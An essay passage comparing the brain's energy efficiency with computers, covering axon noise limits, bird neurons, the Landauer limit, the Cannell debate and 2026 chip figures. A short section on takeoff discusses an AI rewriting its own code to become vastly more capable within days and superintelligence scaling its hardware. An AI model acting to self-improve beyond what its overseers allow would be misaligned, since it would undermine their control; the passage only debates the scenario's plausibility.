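Cells build structures from proteins in water, using fairly weak chemical forces. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond takes about 20 times as much energy as a cell gets from splitting one ATP molecule. Some bacteria make microscopic metal crystals but cannot join them into a continuous piece such as a wire. Bostrom and Sandberg also think it unlikely that animals could have evolved fast silicon chips, however useful they might have been.

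They add the condition that evolution must also have lacked any other way to get the same effect. Animals never evolved copper wire, but evolution partly solved the problem by giving many long axons a fatty coating that speeds up their signals. The fastest axons carry signals at about 100 metres a second, while signals in a computer's wires travel at roughly half the speed of light, according to Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency*, which makes them more than a million times faster.

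Evolution can also get stuck on a design when a better one is possible. An engineer can remove a part in one step, but evolution works through small changes, each of which has to leave an animal that can compete. Bostrom and Sandberg's example is the appendix. Before surgery existed, people might have been better off without one, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so shrinking it gradually would have made things worse before it made them better.

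Even an improvement that evolution can reach may spread slowly. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 percent takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to go from one in 10,000 people to half the population. One that raises fitness by 10 percent takes 2,300 years. A mutation that cut the brain's energy use by 1 percent would cut the body's by 0.2 percent. If fitness rose by the same 0.2 percent (a crude assumption), the mutation would need about 115,000 years to spread that far. Our species is only a few hundred thousand years old, so mutations that save small amounts of energy could easily still be spreading.

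### Why axons cannot get much thinner

The brain's materials also limit how small its parts can be. An axon carries a spike using sodium channels, which are protein pores in its membrane. When the voltage rises at one point, the channels there open, sodium flows in, and the current raises the voltage at the next point along the axon. Channels also open at random. A single random opening has little effect in a wide axon, but a thin axon has a higher electrical resistance, so the same sodium current changes the voltage more and can open neighbouring channels, setting off a false spike.

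Thin axons also have fewer channels, so the randomness averages out less. If each channel is rarely open and 10,000 are open on average, the actual number typically differs from that average by about 100, or 1 percent. If only four are open on average, it typically differs by about two, or 50 percent.

In 2005 Aldo Faisal, John White and Simon Laughlin used simulations to calculate how thin an axon can be before false spikes disrupt communication. *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2007) describes their finding that the rate of false spikes rises exponentially as an axon gets thinner, and that they disrupt communication below a diameter of 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres. This limit matches the thinnest axons known across species. Many other axons are not much thicker. Those that link nearby neurons in the cortex average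 0.3 micrometres, and one major set in the cerebellum averages 0.2.

This limit increases the brain's volume and energy use. An axon half as wide would take up a quarter of the volume and have half as much membrane to recharge after each spike, and a cubic millimetre of grey matter can hold up to four kilometres of these fibres. Noise also prevents cell bodies from being smaller than about 3 micrometres. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding* adds that very small compartments would have no room for the mitochondria needed to power their spikes, since mitochondria make most of a cell's ATP.

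Axons above the limit are still noisy. Faisal and Laughlin simulated a squid-type axon 0.2 micrometres wide and found about one false spike a second. Real spikes also became less precisely timed as they travelled, so after two millimetres each carried about 2.6 bits instead of 3.5. That rate of false spikes would be disastrous in the human cortex if Lennie is right that its neurons fire only 0.16 times a second on average, because false spikes would outnumber real ones by about six to one. Presumably human axons are less noisy than the simulated one, or Lennie's estimate is too low.

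The loss of timing may also explain why no animal has anything like a computer's clock, which keeps all the parts of a chip in step a billion or more times a second. In the same simulation, the timing of spikes arriving at a neuron two millimetres away was precise only to within 2 or 3 milliseconds at best, so a clock made of such axons could tick a few hundred times a second at most. A fast clocked design was therefore never available to evolution, though it would not necessarily use less energy.

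Axons come impressively close to the noise limit, which suggests that selection has used ion channels about as well as they allow. But metal wires have no ion channels, so this limit doesn't apply to them. The closer the brain is to the limits of its materials, the more a rival design could gain by using different ones.

### Small neurons in clever birds

Birds show that biology has more than one good way to build a brain. For *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues turned brain tissue into a uniform soup and counted the neurons' nuclei in samples. Parrots and songbirds (which include crows) had on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Parrots and crows also had an unusually large share of their neurons in the pallium, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex in mammals. The University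 of Vienna's *Birds Pack More Neurons into Smaller Brains* suggests that flight selected for low weight.

*Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues, 2022) measured how much energy those neurons use. The researchers injected pigeons with radioactively labelled glucose, tracked it through the brain with a scanner and calculated how much glucose each gram of tissue used. They then divided by the number of neurons per gram and found that each neuron used about a third of the mammalian average.

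It is unclear why the figure is so low. Von Eugen thinks that the small size of bird neurons can't be the whole explanation, and suggests that warmer bodies or a better layout might help. In Scientific American's *Pigeon Neurons Use Much Less Energy Than Those of Mammals*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who worked on the 2016 count, says the difference is "exactly the math you'd expect" from how densely birds pack their neurons. If a gram of brain uses about the same energy in either animal, and the bird fits three times as many neurons into it, each bird neuron uses about a third as much energy. In that case, smaller cells may be the whole explanation.

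If human neurons could do their present work on a third of the energy, the brain would need about 7 watts instead of 20. The pigeons don't show that this is possible, because neurons don't all do the same amount of computation. Birds lack the long-branched pyramidal neurons of the mammalian cortex, and *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* argues that birds may need more neurons to do the same job. A bird with 86 billion neurons would also need much longer axons than a pigeon does. Pigeons are also not the cleverest birds, and when the study came out, von Eugen still wanted to measure crows and parrots.

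Comparing whole brains avoids the problem of judging how much one neuron contributes. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) reports that crows and parrots, whose brains weigh 10 to 20 grams, can perform about as well as chimpanzees, whose brains weigh 400 grams. If both kinds of brain use similar energy per gram, the birds achieve similar results with a twentieth of the power or less. Barton and Barrett would object that such comparisons pick out skills that people happen to admire and ignore everything else the two brains do. A chimpanzee's brain also has a very different body to control.

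Even so, the birds make it hard to believe that the primate brain is the best that neurons can do at every level of ability, though they are much weaker evidence about human brains. No bird does the range of things people do, so we can't tell from birds whether a brain could do them on 7 watts instead of 20. The energy saving might also shrink or disappear in a brain as large as a human's.

### The dispute over adaptationism

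Biologists have argued for decades about how far to trust explanations that treat living things as good designs. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin attacked what they called the adaptationist programme. They accused their colleagues of dividing an animal into separate traits, assuming each was the best solution to some problem, and inventing a new problem whenever the old one didn't fit. Spandrels are the tapering spaces between the arches that hold up a dome. A dome on arches has to have them, though those in St Mark's in Venice display mosaics so well that they might seem to exist for that purpose.

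The brain's short wiring saves energy, but that saving could be a spandrel in this sense, since short wires also save space. Gould and Lewontin also wanted biologists to take chance and the constraints of growth more seriously.

The standard reply is that models of optimal design make predictions that can fail. Geoffrey Parker and John Maynard Smith argued in *Optimality Theory in Evolutionary Biology* (1990) that researchers using these models assume that animals are optimal rather than trying to prove it. They use the assumption to test a particular idea about what an animal is trading off and what limits its options. If the prediction is wrong, the researcher has misunderstood the trade-off or the limits.

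This is a fair defence as long as researchers can't keep changing the limits until the model fits. The work on axons largely avoids that problem. The minimum diameter follows from how ion channels behave, and a working axon half as wide would refute that limit. Levy and colleagues' search for a definition of computation that makes neurons optimal is much closer to what Gould and Lewontin criticised.

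The defence doesn't support the view that the brain is the best possible substrate. An optimality model identifies the best design that can be built from certain parts, in this case ion channels, membranes and ATP. Even if the brain matched that design perfectly, a design built from other parts might be better.

### The argument from convergence

Gould also thought that if the history of life ran again, it would produce quite different animals and minds. In *Evolution of Brains and Computers*, Solé and Seoane (2022) counter with the many cases in which separate lineages evolved the same solution, such as camera-like eyes, which arose independently in several groups. If lineages keep evolving the same solution from different starting points, there may be few good solutions, and evolution is less likely to have missed a much better one.

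Birds and mammals are another example. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared the development of brain circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. Circuits that do similar jobs came from different regions of the embryo and formed at different times. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, likened them to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately. Octopuses are more distantly related, but they also have layered brain regions and solve some of the same problems as vertebrates, although eight extra clusters of neurons control their arms with some independence.

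Cannell adds that primates, whales and elephants separately evolved very large brains along with lifespans of over 40 years. But these brains differ considerably, and only humans have human-like intelligence. By his figures, the number of neurons in the neocortex, the layered sheet that makes up most of the cortex, varies about sixfold, from 6 billion in elephants to about 20 billion in humans and 37 billion in long-finned pilot whales.

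All these animals' brains are also made of the same kinds of cell. If every lineage has to work with neurons and ion channels, similarities between their brains may show the best way to use neurons, but not whether a different substrate would be better. Comparisons with engineering are more useful here, because silicon chips share no ancestry with brains.

Solé and Seoane's main example from engineering is Rent's rule, which describes how many connections leave a block of a circuit. If the block has *N* components with an average of *k* connections each, the number leaving it is

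*C* = *k* *N*<sup>*p*</sup>,

where *p* is between 0 and 1. With *p* at 0.75, a block 16 times as large has only 8 times as many connections to the outside, so most of the added wiring stays local. Both brains and large chips follow a rule of this form. Cannell points to a likeness in timing as well. In the millisecond between a neuron's fastest spikes, a signal in the fastest axons travels about 10 centimetres, and a signal in a computer travels roughly as far in one tick of a billion-a-second clock. Either distance is about enough to cross the device.

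Not all of these similarities are independent. Artificial networks trained to recognise objects develop units whose activity matches that of neurons in the human visual system, but their designers had borrowed the layered arrangement from the visual cortex. The similarity described by Rent's rule is harder to attribute to copying, since chip designers were trying to save wire.

There is good reason to think that the brain's wiring is well laid out, but this doesn't favor tissue over silicon, because the same layout works in both materials and engineers can copy it.

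## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computation?

Evolution could only produce brains made from cells, but some physical limits apply to every material. The best known in computing is the Landauer limit, the minimum heat a device must release to erase one bit, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. If the brain ran close to this limit, no machine that erased as many bits could use much less energy. Published estimates place the brain anywhere from just above the limit to a hundred million times above it.

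### The cost of erasing a bit

Erasing a bit means setting it to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever its value was before. A box with one gas molecule inside and a removable wall across the middle can store a bit. The bit is 0 if the molecule is on the left and 1 if it is on the right. To erase the bit, we remove the wall and slowly push a piston in from the right until the molecule has only the left half to move in. This sets the bit to 0 without anyone having to check which side the molecule was on.

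The piston has to push against the molecule's collisions. One molecule in a volume *V* exerts an average pressure of *kT*/*V*, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Adding up the work as the volume shrinks from *V* to *V*/2 gives

*W* = ∫ (*kT*/*V*) d*V* = *kT* ln 2.

A gas molecule's average energy depends only on its temperature, which stays the same if the piston moves slowly. All of the work therefore leaves the box as heat.

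Any device that erases a bit must release heat, because total entropy can't fall under the second law of thermodynamics. Erasure takes the bit from two equally likely states to one, which lowers its entropy by *k* ln 2, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much. Heat *Q* released into surroundings at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so *Q* must be at least *kT* ln 2.

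Levy and colleagues point out that communication theory gives the same number. A channel of bandwidth *B* that receives a signal of power *P* against thermal noise can carry at most *B* log₂(1 + *P*/*kTB*) bits a second. As the signal gets weaker, the maximum number of bits per joule rises toward an upper limit of 1/(*kT* ln 2).

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, *kT* ln 2, is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could power about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second, or about 7 million per second for each of 10^15 synapses.

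In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the physics of computation, considers this figure a reasonable rough upper bound on the bits a brain could be erasing. He expects it to be a large overestimate, however, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel also expects a large overestimate, partly because most of what generates entropy in a brain, such as cell maintenance, has nothing to do with computing.

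Wolpert also warned that Landauer's formula covers only a simple case, in which both values of the bit are equally likely. The modern version multiplies *kT* by the drop in entropy, so a bit that is already 0 nine times out of ten needs only 47 percent as much energy to erase. Applying this properly to a brain, which constantly takes in new information and whose bits are correlated, would be a large research project. Wolpert said we are "basically clueless" about how the brain computes, so nobody can even state the problem precisely, though people have still offered answers.

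### Estimates eight orders of magnitude apart

The largest estimated gap comes from dividing the brain's energy use by the information its neurons produce. Levy and Calvert say that a neuron's computation uses 10^8 times as much energy per bit as the physical minimum. Figures from their 2020 paper allow a rough check. If the cortex spends 0.2 watts on computation, and each of its 19 billion neurons (Lennie's count) produces 7 bits a second, then each bit takes about 1.5 × 10^-12 joules, or about 5 × 10^8 times the Landauer limit, even without counting the energy used for communication.

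Levy and colleagues (2014) reach a similar answer from the physics of one cell. A neuron's membrane stores charge like a capacitor, and its voltage has to rise by about 16 millivolts before the neuron fires. With a capacitance of 300 picofarads, this takes about 2.7 × 10^-13 joules. If each spike carries six bits, each bit takes 4.5 × 10^-14 joules, more than 15 million times the limit. Levy and colleagues note that including inhibitory inputs and leaking charge, which this estimate ignores, would make it about 100 times larger.

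Measurements give similar figures. *Brain activity and cognition* cites blowfly research by Simon Laughlin's group, which found that processing visual information takes around 5 × 10^-14 joules per bit. A 2025 physics talk, *Overcoming thermal fluctuations requires large energetic costs for biological computation*, says that the measured energy used to send signals between neurons is at least a million times higher than bounds of about *kT* per bit. It argues that the signals take so much energy because they have to overcome random thermal motion. If so, neurons could be far above the Landauer limit and still have little room to use less energy, given how they work.

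In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, gave a smaller gap. He estimated that brains use roughly 500,000 times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires (quoted in Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, 2023). He attributed this gap to the thousands of ions that neurons have to pump back after each spike. He contrasted neurons with ATP synthase, the protein that makes ATP, which he thought might be close to 100 percent efficient. Wolpert's example of an efficient biological machine is the ribosome, which builds proteins from genetic instructions using only about a hundred times the Landauer limit. He expected neurons to do much worse.

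Cannell's estimate differs from Yudkowsky's by several orders of magnitude. In his 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency*, he concludes that the brain is probably within about one order of magnitude of the physical limit for its size. If size is not restricted, he allows that the brain could be a few orders of magnitude from the limit.

Ma and Guo (2026), in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, report the smallest gap between the brain's energy use and the physical limit. They calculate that the brain's computing and communication need at least 2.37 watts and use about 3, an efficiency of 79 percent. *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (Wang, 2026), a commentary in the same journal, calls the findings "truly astonishing" and repeats them without an independent check.

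### Cannell's energy argument

Cannell starts with reliability. A device stores a bit by putting an energy barrier between 0 and 1, like the wall in the box, but random thermal motion sometimes carries the bit over the barrier. The chance of this on any one attempt is roughly e^(-*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the height of the barrier. If the barrier is only as high as the Landauer limit, the chance is one half, so the stored value is useless.

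Cannell measures energy barriers in electronvolts. One electronvolt is 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, about 54 times the Landauer limit at body temperature. With a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts, the chance of an error is about 2 percent, and with a barrier of 1 electronvolt, it is less than one in 10^16. Cannell therefore estimates that a bit requires about 0.1 electronvolts if the device can tolerate frequent errors and about 1 electronvolt if it can't.

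A synapse must also represent quantities, since its effect can be weak, strong or anything between. It does this with a flow of charged particles, whose number varies at random. If *N* particles cross on average, the number typically varies by about √*N*. Telling apart 256 strengths (8 bits of precision) requires this variation to be no larger than one step, or *N*/256, so *N* must be at least 256², or about 65,000. Cannell's formula gives about 100,000.

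If each synaptic operation uses 100,000 particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, it takes 10,000 electronvolts, or 1.6 × 10^-15 joules. A brain performing 10^14 synaptic operations a second would then need at least 0.16 watts for them. Cannell gives a range of 0.1 to 1 watt to allow for more operations.

This result depends heavily on the 8-bit figure, because each extra bit of precision takes four times as many particles. The measurements Cannell cites from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, suggest an average of around 5 bits, which by the same simple rule would need only 1,024 particles. He replies that most synapses could be much less precise without changing the total much, because the few precise ones would use most of the energy. He also points out that 100,000 is close to estimates of how many ions cross the receiving membrane when a typical synapse is active. But a device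 that works differently from a synapse might do the same job with fewer particles.

Finally, Cannell estimates the energy needed to send a bit along a wire. He divides the wire into tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron with an energy of 1 electronvolt, and treats each tile as a device that uses energy to copy a bit from its neighbour. A reliable signal then uses about 10^-19 joules per bit for every nanometre it travels, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). He thinks weaker signals and complex error correction could reduce this to 10 femtojoules per millimetre.

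His figures imply that the brain has about a million kilometres of axons and other fibres, or 10^18 nanometres. If each stretch carries 10 bits a second at 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometre, the wiring needs about 1 watt. Adding the synapses brings the minimum to between 1.1 and 2 watts. Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts, which is 5 to 9 times the minimum. The usual estimate of 20 watts is 10 to 18 times the minimum.

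### What thermodynamics requires

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, disputes every step. A high barrier makes a bit reliable, but a device can in principle recover most of the energy used to raise the barrier when it lowers it again, much as a lift can recover energy on the way down. Only *kT* ln 2 has to be lost as heat, however reliable the bit is.

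Wolpert's account of the physics supports this. A computation uses the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle plus whatever energy the device wastes by working irreversibly, which varies by device. Ordinary chips waste almost all the energy they use, because they discard the energy that represents a bit each time the bit changes. Cannell answered that the same is true of every conventional computer and of brains.

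In the reply, DaemonicSigil also argues that even if the brain's synapses multiply with a noisy flow of ions, physics doesn't require a machine to do the same. A digital device that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards them has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 electronvolts at about 0.02 electronvolts per bit. DaemonicSigil puts Cannell's analog figure at about 6,000 electronvolts, almost 19,000 times as much. If the noise were useful for thinking, the machine could save energy by taking random bits from the heat around it.

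This seems right as a statement about thermodynamics, but it is much less useful as a guide to building anything. Ordinary multiplier circuits erase many intermediate bits as well as their two input numbers, and they need wires between their parts. Reaching 16 erasures would take reversible computing, which avoids erasing intermediate results, but Wolpert doubts that this saves any energy once the machine has to clear its memory for the next job. Cannell complained that the figure ignores every practical multiplier design.

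DaemonicSigil argues that sending a bit along a wire requires no minimum amount of energy, because moving a bit doesn't erase it. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving. Cannell had already accepted that light and superconductors can carry signals with very little loss. But he considered light too bulky for the short connections inside a chip, because its wavelength is about a thousand times longer than an electron's. He also considered superconductors impractical for the foreseeable future. DaemonicSigil replied that some superconductors already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, and that in any case Cannell was now making predictions about engineering.

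### The cable test

In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been impressed by Cannell's essay, offered money to anyone who would check it carefully. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) and the discussion around it drew over a hundred detailed comments. Much of the argument was about whether wires behave like chains of tiles.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces a summary by Steven Byrnes, one of the contest's winners. He says that engineers who know a wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit of length know everything that matters about its electrical behaviour, so the wavelength of its electrons makes no further difference.

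His example is a 100-micrometre wire on a chip, with a voltage that rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. At half the speed of light, a signal crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises along the whole wire practically at once. Cannell's model divides this wire into about 100,000 tiles, each of which has to copy its neighbour. Copying uses energy because two tiles could start in any of four combinations (00, 01, 10 or 11) and have to end in one of two (00 or 11). In the real wire, neighbouring tiles are never at different voltages, so no copying takes place and the Landauer limit doesn't apply to each tile.

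Cannell had a surprisingly good argument for his tile model. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, a reader used the capacitance of a typical chip wire, about 1.3 × 10^-10 farads per metre, to estimate the energy needed to charge it. Cannell calculated that his model predicts almost exactly the same capacitance if each tile holds one electron at one volt. He thought the chance of a coincidence was practically zero.

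The match is less impressive at other voltages. Charging a wire takes ½*CV*² of energy, where *C* is the wire's capacitance and *V* its voltage. At one volt this is 65 femtojoules per millimetre, close to Cannell's 100. At a tenth of a volt, the energy falls a hundredfold to 0.65, while Cannell's figure falls only to 10, so real wires would use about a fifteenth of his supposed minimum. Noise makes such weak signals harder to read, but engineers can calculate how much harder, and the tiles don't help them do so.

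Another contestant, Ege Erdil, suggested looking for an ordinary cable that beats Cannell's bound, but doubted that any would. A contestant called spxtr then did the calculation for a thick coaxial cable 100 metres long. With an input of 1 watt at 5 gigahertz, the cable turns about nine-tenths of the power into heat and delivers the rest to the other end. By the channel formula given earlier, the remaining signal can carry about 160 billion bits a second. The heat comes to roughly 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of the minimum Cannell had described.

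This calculation assumes a receiver that can use all the capacity the formula allows, though spxtr found that making the noise ten or a hundred times stronger hardly changed the answer. The cable is also much thicker than a wire on a chip, but a minimum for all wires would have to hold for thick ones too, so the example refutes Cannell's bound as a law of physics. The losses in real chips, which spxtr put at 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, come from engineering constraints.

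The critics' results lower the theoretical minimum energy for wiring but don't change how much energy axons use, so the brain's wiring is further from the limit than Cannell thought.

### A narrower claim

When critics pressed him, Cannell said he had meant only conventional irreversible computers, the kind people know how to build and the kind he takes the brain to be. He agreed that he should be more careful to write "limits for conventional computation". The essay refers to fundamental limits, but in his summary for the contest he claims only that the brain is near the Pareto frontier for practical 10-watt computers and makes reasonably good trade-offs between size, speed, heat and energy.

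Gietelink Oldenziel at first sided with Cannell. The prize announcement calls DaemonicSigil's reply an unconvincing retreat to the weaker claim that exotic machines might break the limits. Gietelink Oldenziel had given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but by July, after the contest, was "much more skeptical" of them and thought the tile model was probably invalid. Gietelink Oldenziel is a self-described layman, but had read the whole debate and initially agreed with Cannell, and still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible and important.

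The narrower claim could well be true, and it matters to anyone who wants to know what the next few generations of chips can do. But it doesn't cover every physically possible machine. DaemonicSigil explains that a proof based on the second law would rule out even inventions that nobody has thought of yet, because the law has survived every revolution in physics. An argument that superconductors are impractical and light is too bulky, however, holds only if nobody solves either problem or finds a third way to move bits using little energy.

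### How many operations does the brain perform?

Ma and Guo base their 79 percent on the number of operations the brain performs, multiplied by the least energy each could take. The estimate doesn't depend on tiles or ions, and anyone can check which of the numbers affects the result.

Ma and Guo's count comes from a model they call a neural sphere, a group of simulated neurons placed on the surface of a ball because that arrangement uses the least energy. The neurons settle into repeating patterns of activity, which they treat as stored information. Different starting conditions can lead to different patterns. They simulated networks of up to 15,600 neurons and scaled the results up to 86 billion, which gave an estimated brain memory capacity of 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, several thousand times the highest earlier estimate they cite.

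Ma and Guo converted patterns to floating-point operations, the kind of arithmetic that supercomputers do, in two ways. They counted either the output of a single spike or the amount of memory that the network can work on each second as a certain number of operations. They acknowledge that their spheres are badly suited to such arithmetic. One conversion gives 1.72 × 10^18 operations a second and the other 6.24 × 10^18, and they used the higher number for the limit.

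The limit of 2.37 watts is what the Landauer formula gives if each operation erases 128 bits, the size of two numbers in the format supercomputers use:

6.24 × 10^18 × 128 × 2.97 × 10^-21 joules = 2.37 watts.

Now suppose instead that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second and that each erases 16 bits, as in DaemonicSigil's multiplication. The same formula gives 4.7 millionths of a watt. The brain's 3 watts is then about 630,000 times the minimum, close to Yudkowsky's half a million. Other choices give other answers:

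| Operations per second | Bits erased per operation | Least possible power | How many times larger 3 watts is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.24 × 10^18 | 128 | 2.37 watts | 1.3 |
| 1.72 × 10^18 | 128 | 0.65 watts | 4.6 |
| 10^15 | 16 | 47 microwatts | 63,000 |
| 10^14 | 16 | 4.7 microwatts | 630,000 |
| 10^14 | 1 | 0.3 microwatts | 10 million |

The result depends mostly on the estimated number of operations. The minimum possible power is about 500,000 times lower in the fourth row than in the first. Bits per operation account for a factor of 8 and the number of operations for the remaining factor of 62,400. The figure used for the brain's power matters much less, since using 20 watts instead of 3 changes every gap by less than a factor of seven. Even Ma and Guo's own lower operation count would reduce their figure from 79 percent to 22 percent.

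Their higher count, about 8 × 10^20 bits erased by the brain each second, is hard to believe. If all 86 billion neurons fired once a second, each spike would have to account for more than 9 billion bits, whereas Levy and colleagues assume six bits per spike. Even if each spike's bits were divided among 5,000 synapses, each synapse would have to account for almost 2 million.

*Upper Limit on the Thermodynamic Information Content of an Action Potential* (Street, 2020) calculates that, under Landauer's principle, a single spike in a typical cortical neuron uses enough energy to process hundreds of billions of bits. Street takes this to suggest that a spike could carry much more than the one bit researchers often assume. But the limit may be this high just because spikes use a lot of energy. We would need evidence that the extra bits exist and that the brain uses them.

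Ma and Guo call their limit "merely a rough reference", which is fair. They also say that the high efficiency supports their estimates of the brain's memory and computing power. This is circular, because they calculated the efficiency from the computing power. If their estimate of computing power had been 30 percent higher, it would have implied that the brain breaks the Landauer limit, and they would have had to conclude that the estimate was wrong.

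Cannell's estimate also depends on how much computation he attributes to each synaptic operation. In the discussion under the prize announcement, a commenter asked how a brain could be near the limit when every spike involves about 10,000 molecules of transmitter at a synapse and thousands of ions, all moving irreversibly. Cannell replied that a synapse reads a stored strength, multiplies by it, and updates it as the brain learns, which he thinks takes around 8 bits of precision. He agreed that a synapse would be wasteful by many orders of magnitude if it did only the simplest one-bit operation.

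The two sides largely agree on how much energy a synapse uses but disagree on how much useful computation it does. A reader of Cannell's essay complained that this kind of comparison finds the brain "perfectly efficient at being itself". If we count everything a synapse does as computation, very little energy is wasted. But we can't use the Landauer limit to work out how much of that activity a machine would need to think as well as a person.

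### Watts and takeoff

Cannell wrote his essay because he thought we could use the answer to predict how quickly AI could overtake people. If the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits, engineers who matched it could still improve their hardware a millionfold, which would take perhaps two decades at the usual rate for chips. AI systems that helped design their own hardware might make that progress much faster, which people in this debate call a hard takeoff. If the brain is already close to the limits, matching it would use up most of the possible improvement, and Cannell expects a slower takeoff.

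The most common reply is that a limit on computation per watt doesn't cap the total computation of a system that can use more watts. In a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, habryka pointed out that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory. Another reader compared brains with birds, which fly very far on each calorie. An airliner flies less far per calorie, but jet fuel is cheap and the airliner gets from New York to London much sooner.

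The electricity for a machine as capable as a person would be cheap even if the machine needed a thousand times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour. A one-gigawatt power plant could run 50,000 such machines. Cannell replied that even the world's entire energy production, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would support only 250 million of them. That limits how far AI could spread without better hardware, but 250 million tireless experts would be enough to transform the world. Cannell also agreed that chip supply was a much tighter bottleneck than electricity in 2023. Byrnes wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that he didn't think their dispute about wires mattered directly to the danger from AI.

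Cannell says in his defence that he was arguing against a particular scenario, in which an AI only slightly smarter than people rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days, on the same hardware. More power plants and chip factories couldn't help it on that timescale, but better code could. A program that needs a tenth as many operations for the same task can do ten times as much on the same chip, without any change in the energy per operation.

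Cannell can rule this out only if the brain's learning methods, as well as its hardware, are close to the best possible. He believes these methods are fairly efficient, and thinks the success of large neural networks, which he had predicted, supports his view. But he describes this part of his case as "softer and less quantitative". The Landauer limit doesn't support it either, because it sets the minimum energy needed to erase each bit, not the number of bits a good thinker has to erase.

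## Do synapses or chips perform more operations per joule?

Chips are also far above the Landauer limit, so we can't use the brain's distance from it to determine whether brains or chips use less energy. A more direct test is to compare how many operations each performs per joule, again counting one synaptic operation as one multiply-and-add.

### Counting spikes at synapses

In *More than MACs*, Wilkie Olin-Ammentorp of Argonne National Laboratory starts with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average firing rate of 0.7 spikes a second. Multiplying these gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations a second, and dividing by the brain's 20 watts gives 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per joule.

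Olin-Ammentorp compared this range with a survey of 170 AI accelerators. Most performed fewer than 3.5 trillion operations per joule, so the brain was more efficient even on the low estimate. But some chips that store numbers in 4 or 8 bits approached or passed that figure. If current trends continue, a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic operation within the next decade.

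The result for the brain is only as accurate as the assumed firing rate. Applying Lennie's estimate for the cortex, 0.16 spikes a second, to the whole brain would lower the range to between 0.8 and 8 trillion operations per joule. Other researchers take four spikes a second as typical, which would raise it to between 20 and 200 trillion. The firing rate also isn't independent of the number of synapses, because a spike that reaches more synapses uses more energy. A brain with 10^15 synapses may not be able to sustain the same firing rate as one with 10^14, which makes the top of the range less likely than the bottom.

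### The chips of 2026

Newer chips do better than most of those in the survey. NVIDIA's specifications for its Vera Rubin system, now in full production, describe a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin accelerators. Dividing the site's advertised speed by its power gives these peak figures:

| Precision | Operations per joule (trillions) | Multiply-and-adds per joule (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 14 | 7 |
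| 8-bit | 7 | 3.5 |
| 16-bit | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Chip makers count a multiply-and-add as two operations, so the last column is the right comparison with synapses. If the survey follows the same convention, its figures need halving too. At 8 bits, Rubin's peak equals the low estimate for the brain. At 4 bits, it is twice the low estimate but a fifth of the high one.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum for conventional chips at around 100 femtojoules per operation, which would leave them little room to improve. But Rubin's peak 4-bit performance already works out to 71 femtojoules per operation, so any such minimum must depend on numerical precision.

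Low precision can make a language model less accurate. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025), which tested the generation before Rubin, reports that 4-bit numbers made a standard measure of text prediction 8.2 percent worse on average, and that some layers of a network need 8 bits. Software can also limit the use of low precision. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) could not test NVIDIA's 4-bit format because the program for running the language models couldn't load them in that format.

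Chips also do much less useful work than their peak figures suggest. In the same *Microbenchmarking* tests, a Blackwell B200 processed 20.63 tokens per joule while training a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the chip performed about 0.16 trillion operations per joule, or 0.08 trillion multiply-and-adds. The low estimate for the brain is more than 40 times higher. A model this small may not use the chip's full capacity, so larger training runs could be more efficient, but they would need to be far more efficient to match even that low estimate.

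### Why one estimate puts the brain far ahead

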